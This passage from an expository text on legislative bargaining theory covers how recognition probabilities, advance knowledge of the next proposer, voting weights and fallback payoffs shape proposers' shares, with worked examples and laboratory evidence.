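The theorem applies to a game with no deadline and any monotonic voting rule, meaning that a winning coalition still wins if more members join it. For any such rule, any discount factors and any division of the prize, there are recognition probabilities that give a stationary equilibrium in which members' expected shares match that division.

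The construction works backward from the shares a designer wants members to expect. Suppose three members decide by majority, δ is 0.9, and the designer wants A, B and C to expect 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the prize. If they do expect these shares, they will accept offers of at least 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18 respectively. To win a majority with the smallest offer, A and B each give C 0.18 and keep 0.82, while C gives B 0.27 and keeps 0.73.

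The designer must now find odds of proposing that make these proposals average out to the target. A receives money only when she proposes, so her chance must be 0.5 divided by 0.82, or about 61 percent. The same reasoning gives B about 35 percent and C about 4 percent. With these odds, members expect what the designer assumed at the start, so the prices were correct and the proposals form an equilibrium.

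To prove that such odds always exist and that none of them needs to be negative, Kalandrakis uses an adjustment that starts from any set of odds, raises the chance of each member who expects less than her target, and then scales all the chances so that they still add up to one. The adjustment is continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one set of odds unchanged. With those odds, nobody can expect less than her target. If someone did, only members below their targets would have any chance of proposing. The rest would expect only payments for their votes, which never exceed their targets. The total would then fall short of the whole prize, which is impossible.

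In one of his examples, one member out of three has all the voting power, so she can pass anything alone and nothing passes without her. She is also more patient than the other two. Yet if she proposes only about 3 percent of the time and the others share the remaining turns equally, she expects one-ninth of the prize and they expect four-ninths each. When they propose, they only have to offer her one-twelfth, because she has so little to gain by waiting.

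Voting rules cannot offset members' chances of proposing in the same way. If two equally patient members have equal chances of proposing and δ is below 1, no voting rule lets one of them expect to get everything. Votes still matter in Kalandrakis's analysis, since changing the voting rule while keeping the chances of proposing fixed changes what members expect to get.

Using the theorem to set the odds has practical limits. The right odds depend on how patient members are, which a designer rarely knows. If δ were 0.5 instead of 0.9 in the three-member example, the odds would have to be about 56, 31 and 13 percent. As with equal chances, the odds also determine only expected shares, and in any one decision with δ at 0.9, A gets either 0.82 or nothing.

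### Odds in proportion to votes

A natural compromise is to give each party a chance of proposing in proportion to its votes. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001), in *Legislative Bargaining Under Weighted Voting*, argued that parties' expected shares are then typically proportional to their votes too. They reasoned, by analogy with markets, that a proposer should have to offer a party with two votes the same share as two one-vote parties combined, because if the larger party demands more, the proposer can turn to the two smaller ones instead.

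Votes here have to measure how useful a party is in forming a majority, which may differ from its number of seats. In the German Bundestag of 2014, four parties had 311, 192, 64 and 63 seats, and a majority took 316. The largest party could form a majority with any one of the others, and the three smaller parties could form one together. The smallest whole-number weights that describe this are 2, 1, 1 and 1, with three needed to win. If the parties' chances of proposing were 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent, their expected shares would be the same percentages.

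The market argument works less well when there are few parties to choose from. Montero, in *Proportional payoffs in legislative bargaining with weighted voting*, points out that the published proof covers only legislatures with enough copies of each party. She shows that the result holds in smaller legislatures exactly when one can assign probabilities to the winning coalitions with the fewest votes so that every party is equally likely to be in the coalition that forms.

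A parliament with parties of 3, 2, 2 and 1 votes, where five votes win, fails this test. A proposer keeps the most by forming a coalition with exactly five votes, which means either the three-vote party and one two-vote party, or the three smaller parties together. Each of these coalitions includes at least one two-vote party, but only the last includes the one-vote party, so the two-vote parties are in greater demand. If the parties are very patient and their chances of proposing are proportional to their votes, each two-vote party expects 28.6 percent of the prize with 25 percent of the votes, while the one-vote party expects 7.1 percent with 12.5 percent.

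Montero checked 378 governments in 14 countries between 1946 and 2001. The model predicts proportional shares in 69 percent of cases, from 28 percent in Italy to 100 percent in Australia and Austria. In the other cases, the smallest parties often lose most. In Belgium in 1972, the two largest parties had weights of 7 and 6. The model predicts the same expected share for both, even though the larger one would have had more votes and a better chance of proposing.

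These figures assume that chances of proposing follow voting weights. If chances and payoffs followed seats instead, the condition would almost never hold. Montero notes that Diermeier and Merlo (2004) found some evidence that parties get to form governments in proportion to their seats.

When votes are unequal, a better chance of proposing can be harmful even without a deadline. In *Bargaining in Legislatures: A New Donation Paradox* (Montero 2023), a party gains by giving part of its recognition probability to another party, even though the recipient never includes the donor in its proposals. This doesn't contradict Eraslan's result, because members in that model have one vote each.

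In the parliament with 3, 2, 2 and 1 votes, when chances of proposing are proportional to votes, the three-vote party proposes 37.5 percent of the time and expects 35.7 percent of the prize. If it gives a third of its chance to the one-vote party, all four parties propose equally often, and the three-vote party's expected share in the same model rises to 37.5 percent.

The donation helps because the one-vote party then requires a larger share in return for its support. Before the donation, the two-vote parties team up with each other and the one-vote party in half of their proposals. Afterwards they turn to the three-vote party instead, which becomes a partner 50 percent of the time rather than 25. Each two-vote party's expected share falls from 28.6 to 25 percent. The donor gains less than two percentage points, and only if the two-vote parties notice that the one-vote party now requires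 more. Many proposers in Amsterdam ignored much larger differences in the shares that partners required.

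## Does it matter if the next proposer is known in advance?

A group that draws its proposers by lot has to choose the odds and whether to draw each name late or announce it a round early. Announcing it early gives the next proposer time to prepare and leaves everyone's chances the same, but Ali and colleagues proved that, under majority rule, it can also give the current proposer the whole prize.

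In the two-round version of the $25 game with a late draw, the first proposer pays two colleagues $4 each and keeps $17. Suppose instead that A makes the first proposal to the group of five and everyone knows that B will make the second. B expects nearly all of the $20 left for that round, so her vote is expensive. C, D and E expect almost nothing, because B will need only token payments to win the final vote. Any of them should accept a few cents, so A gives that to two of them, gives B nothing and keeps almost $25.

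### Why the current proposer can take everything

The general theorem requires that the quota q be smaller than the group, so that a proposal can pass without everyone's consent, and that members can always rule out at least q of the group as the next proposer. If every member is also at least slightly impatient, the first proposer keeps the whole sum in every stationary equilibrium. This holds however the group selects its proposers, and even if some members are more patient or more cautious than others. If the game has a last round, backward induction gives the same outcome without assuming stationarity.

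This outcome is an equilibrium. Every proposer asks for everything, and everyone except the next proposer votes yes. A member who is not next gains nothing by voting no, because the whole sum would then go to the next proposer.

Proving that no other stationary equilibrium exists takes more work, but the argument is short when all members are alike and a simple majority decides. Let λ be the smallest share that any proposer keeps in any equilibrium. With an odd number n of members, the proposer needs (n − 1)/2 votes besides her own. The group can rule out at least (n + 1)/2 members as the next proposer, so even if she is one of them, at least (n − 1)/2 of her colleagues will not propose next.

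If her proposal fails, the next proposer will keep at least λ, so these colleagues can expect at most 1 − λ between them. That is worth δ(1 − λ) today, and she can buy all of their votes for that amount. She therefore keeps at least

1 − δ(1 − λ) = 1 − δ + δλ.

Every proposer can do this, so the smallest share that any of them keeps cannot be lower:

λ ≥ 1 − δ + δλ, which means (1 − δ)λ ≥ 1 − δ.

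Since δ is below 1, dividing by 1 − δ gives λ ≥ 1. The proposer keeps everything.

If δ is 0.9 and every proposer keeps at least 0.64, as with a late draw, the partners can expect at most 0.36 between them in the next round. That is worth 0.324 today, so the current proposer keeps at least 0.676. But if every proposer keeps at least 0.676, the partners can expect at most 0.324 in the next round, worth about 0.292 today, and the current proposer keeps at least 0.708. Each repetition cuts the partners' maximum share by a tenth, so it approaches zero. The argument fails with a late draw because any partner might be the next proposer and keep the large share herself.

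The proof for members who differ works by contradiction. In a group of five with a quota of three, suppose the largest share the current proposer gives a partner is 0.18. The two members she leaves out must each require at least 0.18 to vote yes, or she would have chosen one of them as a partner instead. Together with the partner who gets 0.18, that makes three members who require at least that much. The group can also rule out three members as the next proposer. Since there are only five members, at least one is in both sets of three.

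This member requires a payment of 0.18 even though she will not propose next. If nobody has a δ above 0.9, she can require that much only if some proposer would pay her at least 0.20 in the next round. That proposer would pay 0.20 only if somebody expected at least 0.22 in the round after, and so on. Seventeen rounds after the payment of 0.18, a proposer would have to pay one colleague more than the entire prize. The payment of 0.18 is therefore impossible, and the same argument rules out any other payment above zero.

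### Rotation and the published draw

A fixed rotation always meets the theorem's conditions. If the order is A, B, C, D, E, everyone knows during A's turn that B will propose next. C's turn is two rounds away, but it is worth nothing to her because B would pass a proposal first. She therefore votes for A's proposal even if it gives her nothing, and so do D and E.

With five members, a quota of three and a δ of 0.9, the arrangements compare as follows.

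| How the group chooses proposers | Members it can rule out as next | Current proposer keeps | What members expect before the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent proposer | 4 | 1 | 1 for the proposer, 0 for the others |
| Fixed rotation | 4 | 1 | 1 for the first in line, 0 for the others |
| Draw published one round early | 4 | 1 | 0.2 each |
| Late draw | 0 | 0.64 | 0.2 each |

A proposer under a published draw takes just as much as a permanent proposer, although she has only a one-in-five chance of proposing again in the next round. Both can buy votes from colleagues who will not propose next, so the permanent proposer's power does not come from never losing the role.

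Rotation therefore shares out the prize only across separate decisions. If A writes this year's budget and B writes next year's, each of the five members gets one entire budget in five years. A published draw gives each member the same share on average, but less reliably. The standard deviation of a member's share in one decision is 0.40 with a published draw and 0.23 with a late draw, so a published draw needs about three times as many decisions to even out the shares to the same degree.

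Before the first draw, members who are equally averse to risk would all prefer the late draw, since it gives the same expected share with less spread. Ali and colleagues found that even when members care about inequality, the first proposer still takes everything under a published draw as they become very patient. A partner hates being offered nothing, but she hates the prospect of the same treatment in the next round just as much. If the members dislike inequality enough, they would all rather walk away with nothing than play this game, but they can't commit to doing so.

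### A shortlist can be enough

In theory, the current proposer keeps everything if the group can rule out enough members as the next proposer, even if nobody knows exactly who it will be. This is a weak requirement in a large legislature. In a chamber of 101 members that needs 51 votes, publishing a shortlist of 50 possible proposers is enough, because it rules out the other 51.

Real procedures can unintentionally reveal this much information. Ali and colleagues describe a legislature that draws its chair one round ahead and lets the chair pick the proposer. Each chair recognizes only political allies, but nobody can predict which one. If no member of the 101-seat chamber would have more than 50 people they might recognize as chair, knowing who the next chair is suffices for the theorem to apply. Government formation is similar when parties take turns proposing a government. Members can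 rule out everyone outside the next party in line, which is usually more than half of the chamber if no party is close to a majority.

When a group can rule out fewer than q members as the next proposer, the current proposer's advantage grows with the number it can rule out. Ali and colleagues calculate this for the case where the group learns one round early that d randomly chosen members will not be next, and the others have equal chances. In the group of five, with a quota of three and a δ of 0.9, the first proposer expects to keep a share of 0.64 if no members are ruled out, 0.70 if one is, 0.83 if two are, and everything if three are.

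Individual proposers' shares differ widely from these averages. Suppose the group has ruled out two members as the next proposer. If both are colleagues of the current proposer, she can win their votes by giving them about 0.04 each, and she keeps 0.92. If she is one of the two, she can give about 0.04 to the other but must give about 0.27 to a second colleague, which leaves her with 0.69. If she is the only member ruled out, she keeps 0.58, which is less than she would keep if nobody knew anything about who would propose next.

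The increase is slow at first in large legislatures too. Under majority rule with the same δ, ruling out a quarter of the members raises the proposer's share from about 0.55 to 0.65. Ruling out 40 percent raises it to 0.79, and ruling out half raises it to 1.

Near-certainty about the next proposer also has a strong effect, although how strong depends on patience. Suppose that in every round at least q members each have no more than a 1 percent chance of proposing next. With a δ of 0.9, the proposer never gives a partner more than about 0.08. With a δ of 0.99, that upper limit rises to about 0.50, which is a very weak constraint. The limit is higher because very patient members lose little by waiting for the unlikely draw.

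### Unanimity and the value of a promise

All of this depends on the current proposer being able to leave the next proposer out of the coalition. Under unanimity, the current proposer needs the next proposer's vote too, and must offer her a large enough share to get it.

Early notice then changes who gets more, but not the proposer's average share. In the group of five, she keeps 0.28 on average whether the draw is early or late. She keeps 0.35 if she is announced as the next proposer, because she could expect more from waiting, and 0.26 otherwise.

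A rotation under unanimity extends Rubinstein's (1982) model, in which two people take turns making offers until one accepts. With five members, the first proposer gets 0.24 and the others get 0.22, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16, in the order of their turns. These shares approach equality as members become more patient. Under majority rule, the same rotation gives the first proposer everything, so changing the quota matters far more here than it did with a late draw.

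Ali and colleagues show that if one member holds a veto, so that a proposal needs that member's support as well as a majority, the first proposer may have to share with the veto holder but still gives nothing to anyone else.

The next proposer, B, could also protect herself by promising to divide the money equally. A's colleagues accept little for their votes because they know that B will give them nothing. If B could commit in advance to an equal division, each colleague would expect 0.2 in the next round and refuse anything below 0.18 now. A would then keep 0.64, the same as with a late draw.

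B can do better with a less generous promise, along lines that Ali and colleagues sketch. She could promise nothing to A and C, and divide the unit almost equally among herself, D and E, taking very slightly less than the other two. A can still get C's vote for nothing but needs one more, and B will now accept a smaller share than D or E. A therefore keeps 0.70 and gives about 0.30 to B, who would have received nothing under her earlier promise. The other three members still get nothing.

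A promise like this works only if B cannot go back on it, because once her turn comes she would much rather keep everything. If every future proposer could make promises, each would want to respond to the others', and Ali and colleagues leave open what would happen then.

### If nobody may propose twice

A drawback of random draws is that the same member can be chosen several times in a row, which rotation prevents. A legislature could combine the two by drawing only from members who have not yet had a turn. Kim (2019) analyses this rule in *Recognition without Replacement in Legislative Bargaining*. The group draws each proposer just before the proposal is made, and if every member has proposed and failed, all become eligible again. Kim connects the rule to "one bite at the apple", a phrase that members of Congress use for a chance that comes only once.

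The simplest version ends after one cycle, when all five members have proposed once, and everyone gets nothing if no proposal has passed. Under majority rule, one can solve it from the end:

- In rounds three, four and five, at least two members have already used their turns. They have nothing to wait for and vote for any proposal, so the proposer keeps everything.
- In round two, only the first proposer has used her turn. Her vote is free, but the new proposer needs one more. Each of the other three has a one-in-three chance of proposing next and taking everything, so this vote costs δ/3.
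- In round one, nobody has used a turn except the current proposer. Her four colleagues will divide the whole sum between them if she fails, so each expects a quarter of it, and a vote costs δ/4.

The first proposer needs two other votes and keeps 1 − δ/2, or 0.55 if δ is 0.9. If new cycles can begin, her vote keeps a little value after a failure because she will eventually get another turn, and the second proposer would have to give her about 0.04. The other four members then share 0.96, so the first proposer must offer about 0.215 for each vote in round one and keeps 0.57. Either way, she gets less than the 0.64 from an ordinary late draw.

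The rule makes the next proposer more predictable, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the predictability doesn't help the proposer in round one. At that point the group can rule out only the current proposer as the next proposer, and she already has her own vote. She is no better able to find a partner who will accept a small share, and her colleagues know she will be weak if they refuse. Predictability starts to favour the proposer only later in the cycle. Whoever proposed in round three would keep about 0.90, although in equilibrium the first proposal passes and bargaining never gets that far.

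A ban on repeat turns therefore works only if the next proposer is drawn late. If the legislature announced each proposer one round ahead, the theorem would apply and the first proposer would take everything. Fixed rotation also prevents anyone from proposing twice before the others have had a turn, but under it the first proposer keeps a share of 1 instead of 0.57.

Under unanimity, the ban can even put the first proposer at a disadvantage. In the one-cycle version, she keeps only 1 − δ, or 0.10, while her four colleagues get 0.225 each. The disadvantage disappears when cycles repeat, as she then keeps about 0.22 and the others get slightly under 0.20. Kim shows that adding just one round after the first cycle has the same effect.

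An earlier laboratory test gave the rule mixed support. In *One Bite at the Apple*, Kim (2017) had students at the University of California, Irvine divide tokens in groups of three or seven, under majority rule or unanimity, with the pot shrinking by a fifth after each rejected proposal. Average proposer shares differed from the model's predictions in all four versions. Proposers kept less than those in earlier experiments with ordinary draws, as the model implies, but those experiments used different students.

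After a proposal failed, students were more likely to leave out members who had used their turns. The model predicts that these members would be the most popular partners, because they should accept smaller shares in return for their votes. Kim attributes much of the difference to retaliation, which resembles the grudges that Baranski and Morton found in ordinary draws.

### Do people notice who is weak?

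The theorem assumes that a proposer can work out who will be weak in the next round, and that those members know it too. Ali and colleagues (2019) argued that this assumption is modest. They predict a simple pattern in which proposers ask for everything and a bare majority agrees, with or without a deadline. The equilibrium is more delicate when the next proposer is drawn late, because proposers must sometimes choose partners with exactly the right probabilities.

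Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*. Groups of three divided a prize under majority rule, and the computer formed new groups after every game. In the main version, groups had up to three rounds and got nothing if all three proposals failed. Some groups learned one round early who would propose next, some learned only that one particular member would not, and some learned nothing until the draw.

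The researchers also ran shorter games, designed to pose the same problem with some of the reasoning already done for the students. In the three-round game, whoever proposes last can take everything. The two-round game replaced this last round with a fallback that paid 90 percent of the prize to one member and 5 percent to each of the others. The one-round game replaced another round in the same way. If students held back only because they disliked exploiting their position, the number of rounds should have made little difference.

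The table gives the average percentage that first proposers kept when their proposals passed. It covers the second half of each session, after students had gained some experience. Only students at Irvine, not those at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), played the games with less information about the next proposer.

| Game | Predicted | Irvine | Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 95 | 61 | 70 |
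| Two rounds, both proposers known | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Three rounds, next proposer known | 100 | 43 | 50 |
| Three rounds, one colleague ruled out | 92 | 44 | – |
| Three rounds, current proposer ruled out | 54 | 43 | – |
| Three rounds, late draw | 67 | 41 | – |

In the three-round games at Irvine, early notice should in theory have raised the proposer's share from 67 to 100 percent. Proposers actually kept 41 percent with a late draw and 43 percent with early notice. First proposers in all of these games kept less than half on average, less than theory predicts under any of the arrangements. At Caltech they kept almost exactly half.

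The shares also fell as the games grew longer, and the choice of partners helps to explain why. In the one-round game, nearly every proposer who wanted a single partner chose the weaker colleague, who had a fallback of 5 percent instead of 90. In the two-round game, the right partner was the colleague with the 90 percent fallback, even though she looked stronger. The second proposer would leave her out and win the first proposer's vote with only 5 percent, so she should expect nothing from round two and accept a small share in round one. At Caltech, 88 percent of proposals to a single partner went to her, but at Irvine about two-thirds went to the other colleague. In the three-round game with early notice, Irvine students chose the right partner little more often than they would have by chance.

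Voters also responded less to their own bargaining strength in longer games. In one-round games, members in a strong position rejected more offers than members in a weak one. In three-round games, this difference was smaller at Caltech and absent at Irvine. Inequality had no detectable effect on votes in the one-round game, but in the three-round game voters were more likely to reject an unequal proposal than a more equal one that gave them the same share.

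Proposers adapted to this. At Irvine, the share of proposals that divided the money equally within the coalition rose from 14 percent in one-round games to 83 percent in three-round games in which another member was known to be next. At Caltech, it rose from 15 to 60 percent. Agranov and colleagues calculated that, given how people voted, a proposer in the three-round game would have earned the most by finding one partner and keeping 51 percent at Irvine or 53 percent at Caltech. A purely selfish proposer would therefore have offered something close to an equal split with that partner.

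Their explanation is that an equal split is a hedge against not knowing what others will accept. Imagine a proposer who has no idea how much a partner will demand, so that her chance of success simply rises in proportion to her offer x. If she expects to get d after a failure, her gain from success is 1 − x − d. She should choose x to maximize x(1 − x − d), which gives

x = (1 − d)/2.

If the proposer expects to get 0.2 should her proposal fail, she offers 0.4 and keeps 0.6. If she expects nothing, or doesn't think beyond the current vote, she offers half. She need not care about fairness to make these offers, though a concern for fairness may help explain why many students at Irvine shared with both colleagues.

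Another difference between the games weakens the evidence for this account. Fallbacks are visibly unequal in the one-round and two-round games, but everyone's fallback is zero in the three-round game. People may feel freer to divide money unequally when they start from unequal positions. This cannot explain the drop of about ten percentage points at each university from one round to two, however, because both games had the same unequal fallbacks.

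### What this leaves of the theorem

The timing of the draw seems to matter very little for inexperienced people who cannot talk to each other. This is as much a problem for supporters of the late draw as for Ali and colleagues, because the late draw gave no visible protection at Irvine beyond what the students' equal splits already provided.

Students offered equal splits less often when they knew they would also make the next proposal, although the theorem predicts that the first proposer keeps everything either way. In some three-round games, the first proposer learned that she would also propose second. At Caltech, 32 percent of proposals in this situation were equal splits, compared with 60 percent when another member was next. At Irvine the difference was smaller, 71 percent against 83. People seem to understand the power of keeping the proposer's role more easily than the power of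 knowing who comes next. If so, rotation may limit proposers more in practice than in theory, because it guarantees that they lose the role.

I am wary of extending this to a parliament, if only because legislators have advisers and years of practice. They can also talk to each other, and in other experiments communication brought proposers much closer to the predicted share. The Caltech students, who tend to score higher in mathematics than the Irvine students, were better at finding weak partners in games of every length. Only Irvine students played the games with a late draw, so nobody knows whether early notice would have made a difference at Caltech.

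Evidence from actual legislatures doesn't settle the matter either. Ali and colleagues cite Berry and Fowler (2018), who concluded that the theorem's conditions appear to hold in congressional committees and found that committee chairs have much more influence than most members. But a chair usually keeps the position for some time, so a model with a permanent proposer would also predict that chairs have more influence.

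### Open rules and a late draw

Publishing a legislative calendar gives members time to read a proposal before they vote on it and lets outsiders see that nobody is arranging the agenda in private. But Ali and colleagues point out that a calendar that names the next proposer strengthens the current one. They mention that legislatures could make proposers harder to predict by choosing them more randomly or by making the procedure more obscure. Obscure procedures invite corruption, so the second remedy could easily be worse than the problem.

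A legislature can avoid most of this conflict by holding the draw in public once the vote on the previous proposal has closed. It can announce in advance the odds, the time of the draw and the official who will conduct it, because these details give members no useful information about who will be next. Drawing a name early and keeping it in a sealed envelope is riskier, because someone may look. Ali and colleagues find similar but somewhat weaker effects when members learn privately about their chances of proposing, so even a partial leak could matter.

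The harder problem is preparation. Someone given an hour's notice to propose a budget will probably write a bad one or rely on whichever official has a draft ready. A committee could use the method from the $25 experiment, in which all members submit proposals in advance and one is drawn only after the previous proposal has failed. This takes more work, since most of the drafts will never reach a vote. A committee of five dividing a grant budget could perhaps do it in an afternoon, but it would be unreasonable for a parliament of several hundred.

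## What happens to the proposer's advantage when the fallback changes?

In most of the games so far, everyone got nothing if the group never agreed. Real groups usually have something to fall back on, and it is better for some members than for others. If an American company and its creditors fail to agree on a reorganisation plan, a court may liquidate the company and pay the creditors in order of legal priority. Creditors who are paid first then have much less to fear from failure than those who are paid last. In Romer and Rosenthal's budget example, a worse fallback gave the setter more power, but in a larger group the proposer's power also depends on which members have a bad fallback.

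### A good fallback can be a handicap

Suppose A, B and C hold a single vote on how to divide one unit of money. If the vote fails, A gets 0.2, B gets 0.3 and C gets 0.1, and the remaining 0.4 is lost. Each has a one-in-three chance of proposing, and each accepts any offer at least as good as her fallback.

Under majority rule, the proposer needs one other vote and gets it from the colleague with the lower fallback. A and B would both give C 0.1 and keep 0.9. C would give A 0.2 and keep 0.8. Under unanimity, the proposer has to give both colleagues their fallbacks, so A keeps 0.6, B keeps 0.7 and C keeps 0.5.

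| Proposer | Majority: A | B | C | Unanimity: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

B has the best fallback. She does best under unanimity and worst under majority rule.

Under unanimity, her colleagues have to give her 0.3 whenever they propose. Under majority rule they give her nothing, because another member will always accept less. Her fallback doesn't help her as a proposer either, since what she keeps depends on what C will accept. If her fallback rose to 0.6, she would still expect only 0.30, half of what she would get if the vote failed. If it fell to 0.05, both colleagues would offer her a share for her vote and she would expect 0.33.

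The fallbacks also determine how much the right to propose is worth. Under unanimity, the proposer gets her own fallback plus the 0.4 that would be lost if the vote failed, so she would gain nothing from proposing if the three fallbacks added up to one. Under majority rule, she also gets the fallback of the member she leaves out. For example, A gets 0.9, which is the sum of her own 0.2, the 0.4 and B's 0.3.

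*Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) extends this reasoning to games with further rounds. After each failed proposal, bargaining continues with a fixed probability; otherwise it breaks down and members get their fallbacks. Under unanimity, each member expects her fallback plus an equal share of the total gain from agreement, however likely a breakdown is. Under any smaller quota, if the first proposal passes, the member with the best fallback never has the highest expected payoff. In one example, the fallbacks are 0, 0 and 0.5, and bargaining continues after a failed proposal with probability 2/3. The third member expects 0.67 under unanimity but only 0.25 under majority rule, while the other two expect 0.375 each under majority rule.

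Miller and colleagues also show that a majority can pass an agreement that leaves everyone worse off than a breakdown would. Suppose three members would each get 0.7 from a breakdown, while an agreement gives them only 1 to divide. If talks continue after 90 percent of failed proposals, there is an equilibrium in which the first proposer keeps 0.63, gives one colleague 0.37 and leaves the other with nothing. The colleague offered 0.37 accepts because rejecting the offer would give her 0.7 only 10 percent of the time. The rest of the time, a new proposer would be drawn, and she would get a third on average but might get nothing.

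In some games the fallbacks stop mattering altogether. Agranov and colleagues analyse three rounds with a known order of proposers and no cost of delay. With the fallbacks from the first example and the order A, B, C, one can work backward:

- In round three, C would buy A's vote for 0.2, keep 0.8 and leave B with nothing.
- In round two, B would also buy A's vote for 0.2, because C is now holding out for 0.8. C would get nothing.
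- In round one, C therefore has nothing to wait for, and A takes the whole unit with her vote.

A first proposer who knows who will propose next takes everything under almost any set of fallbacks, just as when everyone's fallback is zero. Improving the fallbacks would therefore not protect the other members.

### Students with unequal fallbacks

In experiments, people respond to fallbacks, though partly for reasons that the theory leaves out. In *Self-Interest, Inequality, and Entitlement in Majoritarian Decision-Making*, Diermeier and Gailmard (2006) had a proposer make a take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide a fixed sum under majority rule. If the offer failed, each player received a known fallback. They mainly varied the proposer's own fallback, which a selfish proposer should ignore when making an offer. In the example above, A offers C 0.1 whether A's own fallback is 0.2 or 0.5.

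Proposers with a better fallback demanded more, and the other players were more willing to accept those demands. Diermeier and Gailmard tested three explanations against the results (self-interest, a preference for equal division and a dislike of inequality), and each failed in important respects. The players behaved as if a fallback were a basic entitlement. If that is how people see fallbacks, choosing proposers by lottery does not remove the advantage of a proposer who has a good one.

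Miller and colleagues tested their own model with 240 students in Bilbao. Groups of three divided 100 tokens worth €0.30 each. After a failed proposal, the game had a one-in-three chance of ending and paying the fallbacks. Half of the students played under majority rule and half under unanimity. Everyone played ten games with each of three sets of fallbacks, which always added up to 60 tokens, so agreement was worth 40 tokens more than breakdown.

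| Fallbacks | Predicted payoffs, majority | Predicted payoffs, unanimity | First proposals passed, majority | First proposals passed, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 | 77% | 46% |
| 0, 20, 40 | 43, 34, 24 | 13, 33, 53 | 78% | 30% |
| 0, 0, 60 | 38, 38, 25 | 13, 13, 73 | 79% | 38% |

Under unanimity, the member with the best fallback received higher offers and earned the most, as predicted. Under majority rule, the others left her out significantly more often, but she earned significantly less than they did only when the fallbacks were 0, 0 and 60. One reason may be that more than a fifth of first proposals failed even under majority rule, and she received the most when bargaining broke down. Proposers also shared more equally with their partners than the model predicts, as they do in other experiments.

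The model predicts that every first proposal will pass, but under unanimity most of them failed, especially when the fallbacks were unequal. With fallbacks of 0, 20 and 40, the passage rate implies that about 23 percent of games would break down right after the first proposal, compared with about 7 percent under majority rule. Each breakdown wasted 40 tokens. Unanimity therefore protects a member's fallback, but it leads to large losses when members disagree about how much a good fallback entitles someone to.

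Fallbacks were much more unequal in the one-round games that Agranov and colleagues ran, where one non-proposer had a fallback of 90 percent and the other had 5 percent. At Irvine, 68 percent of proposals left somebody out, and at Caltech 86 percent did. Proposers who sought the vote of the member with the 5 percent fallback asked for an average of 70 percent for themselves at Irvine and 77 percent at Caltech. Proposers can exploit a weak fallback when they can see it, but they ask for much less than the predicted 95 percent.

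### When today's decision is tomorrow's fallback

In all of these games the rules set the fallback, but in a legislature it is often whatever the members last decided. Diermeier and Fong (2008), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, give the example of entitlement programmes such as Social Security, which stay in force until someone reforms them and which made up more than 60 percent of the American federal budget in 2007. A member voting on such a programme is also choosing where the next round of bargaining will start.

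*Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo* (Kalandrakis 2007) models a committee that has a new unit of money to divide in every period. The committee draws a proposer and votes by majority, and if the proposal fails, the previous period's division applies again. With five or more members, the model has an equilibrium in which the proposer takes the whole unit in every period after the first two, whatever the original division, the members' patience or their chances of being recognized. A proposer who passes a very unequal division runs the risk that the next proposer will use it against her, but in this equilibrium that risk doesn't make proposers more moderate.

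Suppose three members have equal chances of being drawn as proposer, and the current policy gives everything to A. The draw picks B, who proposes to take everything herself. A votes no. C has nothing under either policy, so she loses nothing this period by voting yes. She loses nothing later either, because she will have a one-in-three chance of taking everything in the next period whether A or B holds it now. She votes yes, and B gets everything. Each new proposer can do the same, so if the next draw picks C, she can take everything from B with A's vote.

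In the ordinary late draw, a proposer had to pay for votes because a member who refused got another chance at the same money. Here the next draw takes place however a member votes, so the proposer has to pay only for what the member would lose under the new policy, which is nothing if the member currently holds nothing.

If the committee starts with a more equal division, it takes a little time to reach this point. Suppose A and B hold half each. If the draw picks either of them, she takes everything with C's vote. If it picks C, A and B both have something to lose, so C has to share with one of them and leaves the other with nothing. The same thing can happen again if the next draw picks the member left with nothing. If all three members are equally likely to be drawn, the chance of picking the member with nothing three times in a row is only 1 in 27, but there is no period by which the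 committee is certain to have reached this point.

Five members always get there by the third period:

- In the first period, the proposer needs only two other votes, so at most three members hold anything afterwards and at least two hold nothing.
- In the second, a proposer who already holds something can take everything with the votes of two members who hold nothing. If only two members hold nothing and the proposer is one of them, she has one free vote and must pay for another. Three members are then left with nothing.
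- In the third, every possible proposer has at least two colleagues who hold nothing, and she takes the whole unit.

In the second period, a proposer who needs a member's vote must offer her more than she currently holds. Kalandrakis gives an example in which two of the five members hold nothing, one holds a sixth and the others hold five-twelfths each. If everyone has an equal chance of proposing and δ is 0.9, the member with a sixth asks for 0.26. If she keeps the current policy, there is a two-in-five chance that the next proposer will be one of the members with nothing and will also want to buy her vote. She asks for more than a sixth because she gives up that chance by accepting.

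Members may even vote to give up a small holding. Suppose the two members with nothing had 0.04 each instead, taken from the two largest holdings. Each would vote to let one of the other three take everything. Keeping the current policy would earn her 0.04 now, but if the next draw picked her, she would have to give up 0.26 to win a vote. The chance of that is one in five, so her expected loss is about 0.047 after discounting, which is more than the 0.04 she would earn. If one person held everything, she could overturn that policy without giving up anything for votes.

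Once the committee has reached this stage, a member's average share over time equals her chance of proposing. Someone who proposes 30 percent of the time has everything in 30 percent of periods and nothing in the rest. A better chance of proposing therefore always raises a member's long-run share. It can also lower the share she demands for her vote, whereas in ordinary bargaining it tends to raise that demand. In an example with seven members and a δ of 0.9, two members hold a fourteenth each. The one with a 20 percent chance of proposing accepts 0.14, while the one with a 7 percent chance requires 0.19, because the likelier proposer has more to gain from an unequal policy.

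A permanent proposer also takes everything, but she first has to pay other members for their votes. In another of Kalandrakis's examples, she starts with nothing and her four colleagues hold a quarter each. With a δ of 0.9, she gives two of them about 0.45 each in the first period and keeps about 0.09. From the second period on, she keeps the whole unit. In any later period, then, drawing the proposer by lot does not reduce what the proposer takes and changes only how often each member gets to propose.

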